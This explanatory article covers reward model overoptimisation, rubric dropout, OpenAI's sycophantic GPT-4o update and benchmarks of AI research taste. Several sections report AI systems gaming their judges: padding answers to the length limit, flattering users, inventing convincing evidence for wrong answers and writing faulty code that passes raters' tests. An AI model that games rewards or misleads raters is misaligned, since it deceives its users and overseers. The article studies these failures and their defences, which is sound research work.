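When there is no clear reward, the policy's outputs are scored by a reward model, a rubric, a critic or the model's own confidence. All of these judges make mistakes, and training reinforces high-scoring outputs, including those scored too highly by mistake. Overoptimisation means training against a proxy reward to the point where the proxy keeps rising while real quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

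### Why an accurate judge can fail

Suppose a judge scores 99.9% of ordinary proposals correctly but gives the remaining 0.1% top marks because they contain an odd phrase. A test on 500 proposals would miss this fault 61% of the time. But picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 proposals written by a policy would select one of the judge's mistakes 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then make the phrase more common, as it did with the trigger words in the arithmetic experiments.

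Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study from OpenAI, distinguish this kind of failure from ordinary noise. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. Among proposals that score s points above average, the average quality is above the mean by

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

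If the two variances are equal, a proposal that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point above average in true quality. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring proposals are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall.

Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes as the outputs change. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Suppose the funder's archive contains proposals of 4 to 10 pages, and within that range each extra page adds useful detail and half a point of quality. A judge fitted to the archive would learn to add half a point per page, and a test on other archive proposals would confirm this. A policy trained on this judge might write 20 pages. The judge would add five points for the last ten pages, even if they were padding that made the proposal worse. The archive could not have corrected this error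 because it contains no 20-page proposals.

Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one, and the average is over the trained policy's outputs y. If the starting policy wrote a certain kind of proposal one time in 20, and the trained policy writes only that kind, in the same proportions as before, each such proposal has become 20 times as likely. D is then log 20, or about 3.

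### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues needed a measure of true quality that they could consult as often as they liked, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with its preferences and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then trained a policy against a smaller model and tracked the large model's score. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

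R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of D. The constant α determines how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the smaller model's faults reduce the gain. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it looks like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence D | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
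| 4.00 | 16.0 | 1.23 |
| 6.00 | 36.0 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 |
| 9.00 | 81.0 | −0.89 |

At a distance of 7.39 the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. The score the smaller model gives keeps rising roughly in proportion to the distance, so it doesn't show that the peak has passed.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α. In the example, lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak out to d = 4.48 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimise more.

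Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gain from M comparisons is at most roughly

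σ √(2 × the smaller of D and log M)

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses. Moving further than a D of about log M therefore adds risk without adding much benefit. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling what 300 comparisons can achieve would take 300⁴ comparisons, or about eight billion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gain followed √log M closely, even with a third of the labels randomly flipped, but plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs testing with reinforcement learning.

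### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

Rubrics can fail in the same way. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with a fixed rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks.

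For the eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600, when the training judge still accepted nearly 90% of the criteria. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

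A judge that was merely stricter would have given lower marks throughout, rather than lowering its marks as the other judge raised them. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers did. That judge also graded against rubrics, which can themselves mislead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked trained models with a panel of three frontier judges. They found that even strong judges with a rubric could favour answers that judges without one rated worse overall.

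Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a different random part of each rubric, usually 30% or 50%, at every training step, which requires no extra judging. The judge scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

To see why it might work, suppose two answers each score four points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion worth four points and the other because of four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads shrink to two points on average. But the first answer's lead is either four or zero, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Exploiting one criterion is therefore rewarded less reliably than being better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it is the mechanism.

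The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Questions and model size | Full rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 8 billion parameters | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
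| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |

The science results are encouraging, but the medical gains may be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated the four-billion-parameter medical run with half the rubric left out, and the second run averaged 23.1%, which erases the three-point gain. Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With half the rubric left out, the largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

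Random errors in a reward often only delay learning, so dropout might just have postponed the collapse. To check, Yang and colleagues extended the largest model's runs to two full passes through the questions, and the difference persisted.

Random omission works less well when criteria in a rubric overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. So Yang and colleagues tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two medical runs with random omission, and the stronger one beat both runs that dropped similar criteria together.

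Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the largest model's medical score from 28.2% to 27.0%, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit. Another approach is to write better criteria. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that rubrics designed to distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones substantially reduced overoptimisation. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so mistakes in judging them do the most damage.

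### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

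A small change in weights can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply two points higher. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply scores higher overall when 2w exceeds 1 − w, or when w is above one third. Training would then make flattery more common. However, OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

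OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well. Such trials use thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one partly repeated the measure that training had rewarded and could hardly have revealed that the answers users liked were sycophantic.

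Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", which it says involve "an element of judgment and taste". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. The metrics were favourable, and OpenAI released the update despite these vague doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

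The testers seem to have used tacit judgement, since they noticed a fault they could not name. The funder's reviewers could do the same if a trained model's proposals scored well but seemed wrong to them. But a single case doesn't show how often such doubts are unfounded, and a company that acted on all of them might release very little.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

Human raters can be imperfect judges even when they try to be accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used programming problems and questions about long passages because both have known answers. For the passages, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

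The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general one fitted to votes on chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how raters checked code. Training hardly improved correctness in any of the three cases, but raters approved more of the outputs.

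| | Passages, specific reward model | Passages, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read but still passed the raters' tests.

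Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The raters' mistakes were real, but they may not be a result of ordinary training on human feedback. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

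Other evidence supports that general point, including the shopping chatbot that earned good immediate ratings by giving bad advice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of answers rated perfect to more than 80%. In its shopping tests, the same training increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). People rating research proposals might be even easier to mislead, because they have no answer key to reveal their mistakes.

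### What the defences cost

The usual defences differ in the resources they require and in whether they need a trusted measure of quality, which tacit judgement usually lacks.

| Defence | Main cost | Does it need a trusted measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying near the starting policy | Less improvement | To choose the limit |
| Using several judges | More models to train and run | No, but their errors must differ |
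| Refreshing the judge on new outputs | New labels every round | Yes, for the labels |
| Stopping early | Repeated evaluation | Yes, to find the peak |
| Keeping an evaluator out of training | Expensive grading | The evaluator has to be one |

To keep a policy near its starting point, trainers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from that starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the true reward at a given divergence. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty also restricts useful changes. If the starting policy proposes following up odd results once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always does so has a KL divergence of at least log 1,000, or 6.9, even if every proposal is excellent. Aouad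 and colleagues' rule suggests how fast a limit on the divergence should grow with the amount of data, but it doesn't give the limit's actual value.

Several judges can correct one another if they make different mistakes. A trainer can average their scores, or use the lowest score so that an output has to satisfy every judge. But judges fitted to the same comparisons may all overrate length, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an output is good. According to the title of a study that Yang and colleagues cite, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Using the lowest score also penalises any proposal the judges disagree about, and they are likely to disagree about an unusual but valuable project. Rubric dropout provides some of the benefit of several judges while using only one, but Yang and colleagues needed the stronger judge's scores to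 find out how much of the rubric to leave out.

Refreshing the judge deals with the changing outputs directly. After some training, people compare the policy's new outputs, and the trainer fits the reward model again. Gao and colleagues calculated that k equal rounds would raise the final true reward by

βd log k

if α and β stayed the same in every round. In the earlier example, training to a distance of 6 in one round gives a reward of 0.62. Four rounds of 1.5 each would give 4.78, because each round stops before its own peak. Real gains are probably smaller. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that refreshing reduced overoptimisation but that the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most robust approach, though it left the policy less room to improve.

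Refreshing the judge can't remove a bias that the raters share, such as a liking for flattery. A judge fitted to outcomes is harder to refresh, because new proposals have no outcomes until the funder has carried some of them out.

Stopping early takes little computing and can work better than any change to the reward. In the science experiment, the largest model trained on the full rubric reached 67.5% at its peak, ten points above the later average of the best dropout run. But Yang and colleagues could identify the peak only because they had the stronger judge's scores. Developers can spot some warning signs without measuring quality, such as answers that all reach the length limit or use the same headings. These signs may appear well after the peak, though, and a policy could also settle on one format because that format is good.

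A held-out evaluator supplies the missing measure only if its errors differ from the training judge's. It can be a stronger model, as in Scale's experiments, or people who had no part in the training. Its scores also have to stay out of the reward. Using those scores to choose among many versions of the model optimises against the evaluator too, although choosing among thirty versions does so much less than training on millions of scores would. The funder could reserve a few reviewers as evaluators and never train on their choices. They would catch faults that the other reviewers' choices had introduced by accident, but not a preference that all the reviewers share.

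## Testing whether judgement was acquired

Without a clear reward, it is hard to tell whether training has worked, because a funder with a reliable way to check whether a model chooses good proposals could have used that check as the reward. Researchers have tried three standards: whether a model agrees with experts, whether it predicts known outcomes, and whether its choices turn out well when somebody acts on them.

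| Standard | What the funder would do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Compare the model's choices with its reviewers' | Judgement better than the reviewers', and biases they share |
| Agreement with later outcomes | Have the model pick the successes among finished projects | Projects that nobody funded, and the difference between a bad choice and a sensible gamble that failed |
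| Results of acting on the choice | Fund the model's choices and examine the finished work | How the rejected project would have gone, and how much the result owes to the team rather than the idea |

### Agreement with experts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a benchmark of the first kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, and four of the ten scored the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

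The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it seems to have helped when the researchers were strongly confident. It might help only sometimes because disagreements have different causes. A language model classified the causes of 129 disagreements from the transcripts. It attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a conversation can fix, and another 21% to the researchers weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is closer to a difference in taste.

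Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the labels, so the benchmark largely tests agreement with those two. Like the citation judge's test pairs, the benchmark leaves out close calls.

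Baig and colleagues estimate human experts' accuracy at 77%, but no researcher took the test. For many pairs, only the researcher whose scores set the label had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from different researchers. Suppose one researcher sets the label by giving the odd-result proposal a 4 and the dataset proposal a 2. If a second researcher gave the odd result a 3 and a third gave the dataset a 2, this counts as agreement, even if neither read both proposals. Excluding ties leaves 85 pairs. The 77% is therefore how often other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal as one confident researcher's, and it can't show whether any of them was right.

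The estimate also depends on which pairs it includes. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. Removing the four proposals that appear most often leaves 52 pairs, on which agreement is about 70% and Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, scores 62%. Fable 5 scores 60% on the full set, so its gap with the researchers shrinks from 17 points to 8.

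If a model scores p on n independent pairs, the 95% interval around its score is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.60 and n = 92, the standard error is 0.051, so the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%, and Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The true margin of error is wider, because the pairs share proposals and a model that misjudges one proposal can get as many as ten pairs wrong. Picking the best of many models also favours lucky ones. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would score 60% or more about half the time.

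Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, whereas longer reasoning had not helped on TASTE-BENCH. But the gain is only about 11 more pairs judged correctly, and changing the prompt can matter as much. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's scores and 62% when asked for its own opinion. The benchmark is too small to rank the models.

Readers of the benchmark's announcement objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but argued that a capable model should make better use of its own reasoning time than a scripted debate would. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had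 been able to form a considered opinion. A third worried that Anthropic would train its models to do well on the benchmark. The creator replied that if progress on one hard-to-verify benchmark carried over easily to others, models would probably be much stronger already.

Low agreement among experts can also make an uninformative comparison look like a draw. In a separate trial without discussion, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. But the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so their choices would probably have split evenly whether or not the two kinds were equally good.

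### Agreement with later outcomes

TastyBench, a December 2025 benchmark cited by Baig and colleagues, tests how well models can rank papers by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. It uses 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, ranked by their citations over the first 15 months. Models compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and their score was the correlation between the ranking this produced and the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. Gemini reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

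TastyBench acknowledges that it has no human baseline, so the low scores may mean that the models lacked taste, or that nobody could predict citations from a short summary. Every paper in the benchmark also had at least 20 citations, so the models had no obvious failures to pick out.

Experimental results are less affected by fashion than citations are. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods from the same AI paper and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it access to summaries of earlier papers. On 1,585 later pairs, its order-consistent accuracy was 77.0%, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning. The model was trained to imitate the correct answers, not with reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained it on its own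 explanations as well as the answers, its accuracy was 48.0%.

They also recruited 25 researchers to predict the results of 45 difficult pairs in their own fields. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it.

| Who predicted the 45 results | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts, majority vote | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 64.4% |

The 60.0% overstates the experts' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues used the same 45 pairs to decide who was best. But the system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, and the 95% interval around its score runs from about 50% to 78%. The experts' result also shows a weakness of the first standard, since a model that always agreed with the majority on these pairs would have been wrong about half the time.

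These outcomes don't show whether the problem was worth solving, because both methods in a pair come from the same paper, whose authors had already chosen the question.

### When somebody carries out the idea

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, language models judged the trained model's ideas without anyone carrying them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how much execution changes such judgements in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They used 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, all of which reviewers had scored in an earlier study. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. Researchers received ideas at random within their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours carrying out each one, and wrote a short paper on it. A new group of experts reviewed the papers. Neither the researchers nor the new reviewers knew whether a person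 or a model had written each idea.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | Model's ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores also fell by more than the human ideas' scores, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. It is less certain that the human ideas were better after execution. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, their lead is statistically significant on every measure except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, and when each idea is counted once, the differences after execution could be due to chance.

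Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, but afterwards they could see its results, how much computing it needed and which comparisons were missing. The model also tended to propose studies with human participants, and in six projects the researchers replaced these with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusion. Effort might also explain the result, since people working on human ideas spent an average of 113 hours and those working on the model's ideas spent 94. However, reviewers rated the two groups' code equally for quality.

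Scores before and after execution were weakly correlated in most cases. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. If the same pattern held for a funder, a model trained to excite its reviewers could learn to write proposals that disappoint them three years later. But the study covers only prompting methods and a model from 2024, and newer models may be better at predicting practical problems.

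An agent that does the research itself has to make many more choices. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments.

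The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all of the engineering, although most of the project's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Most of the problems they found were failures of judgement. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

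Criticism did not help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without reconsidering the approach. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions reproduced nearly all of these failures.

Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limitations but consider the papers poor enough that the verdicts were not in doubt. They chose the authors as judges partly because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

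Acting on a model's judgement takes fewer resources when the action is a single computer experiment. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested how well language models could predict which changes to an AI system would work best, using more than 2,600 records of real experiments. Giving the models knowledge gained from earlier experiments improved the correlation between their rankings and the real results by 0.27. The researchers then used the predictions to choose a fixed number of experiments to run. Knowledge from the same research setting raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6%. This is direct evidence that better predictions can lead to better results, at least when a program can score them.

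### How a test can mislead

One common problem is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever option comes first or second. In Baig and colleagues' tests, swapping two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points on average. Order-consistent accuracy penalises this, but it can be hard to interpret. These are three invented models:

| Model | Same choice in both orders | Right when consistent | Order-consistent accuracy |
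|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses separately each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer description | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Has some judgement but is swayed by order | 70% | 74% | 52% |

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models' scores of about 52% as no better than guessing. A model that consistently applied a useless rule would score about that, but so would one with real judgement and a position bias. Reporting how often the model gave the same answer in both orders would help to distinguish these cases. Baig and colleagues instead average the probabilities from both orders, so guessing scores 50% on their benchmark and the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

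A model may also answer correctly because the result was in its training data. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by requiring at least one method in each test pair to date from after the training data ended. They also tried 33 pairs based on unpublished projects, on which the system's accuracy was 63.6%. The drop from 77.0% could be chance, since there were so few pairs, or published papers may have given the system some extra help. Asking a model whether it recognises a paper is an unreliable check. In an informal test in 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes about a paper that came out after the model's release.

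When language models supply both the training reward and the final score, a weakness they share can let scores rise without any real improvement. According to a summary of earlier research in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. If the judges used in training and testing both do this, a model could become less original while its scores rise.

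Testing a judge's accuracy requires both good and bad work. The agents' own AI reviewers rejected their drafts in every round, and the human authors agreed that the papers were poor. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't show the reviewers were accurate, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

A model can also make the right choice for an irrelevant reason, such as the length of a description. To look for such shortcuts, Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features their system might rely on, such as complicated mathematics. For each of 289 features, they split the pairs of methods by whether the better method had more of that feature. Average accuracy was 81.3% when it did and 68.5% when it did not. The system evidently did more than follow any one of these features, but the gap suggests that some of them influenced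 it. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods had little effect.

Irrelevant cues can also hide judgement. On the 18 pairs in TASTE where both proposals answered the same research question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. The instructions told the models to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but their explanations suggest they often relied on it anyway. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' past scores, some models looked for techniques that a particular researcher liked. Those techniques might predict her next score without showing whether a proposal is good.

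### What would count as strong evidence

A strong test for the funder would use new proposals whose results don't exist yet, so the model could not have read about them. The funder would give the model and the reviewers the same information and record their choices before the results came in. It would show the model each pair of proposals in both orders, and check the model's accuracy separately on pairs where obvious cues, such as length or a famous laboratory, pointed to the worse proposal. Estimating an accuracy of 60% to within three percentage points either way would take about 1,000 independent pairs.

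The trained model would have to beat both its untrained version and an untrained model given the best instructions the reviewers could write. At Bridgewater, written instructions provided most of the improvement over a plain prompt. Only a lead over the instructed model would suggest that training had taught the model something the experts couldn't put into words. Testing the model in a field its training did not cover would show how far the judgement extends.

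Someone would also have to act on the choices. When the model and the panel disagreed about two proposals, the funder could fund one of them at random. People who didn't know which side had chosen a project would judge the finished work. Suppose 60% of the model's choices succeeded, compared with 50% of the panel's. The difference would reach twice its standard error after about 200 projects on each side. If the two disagreed 100 times a year, the funder would need four years to start enough projects and another three for the last to finish. With computer experiments that take hours, the same test could take weeks.
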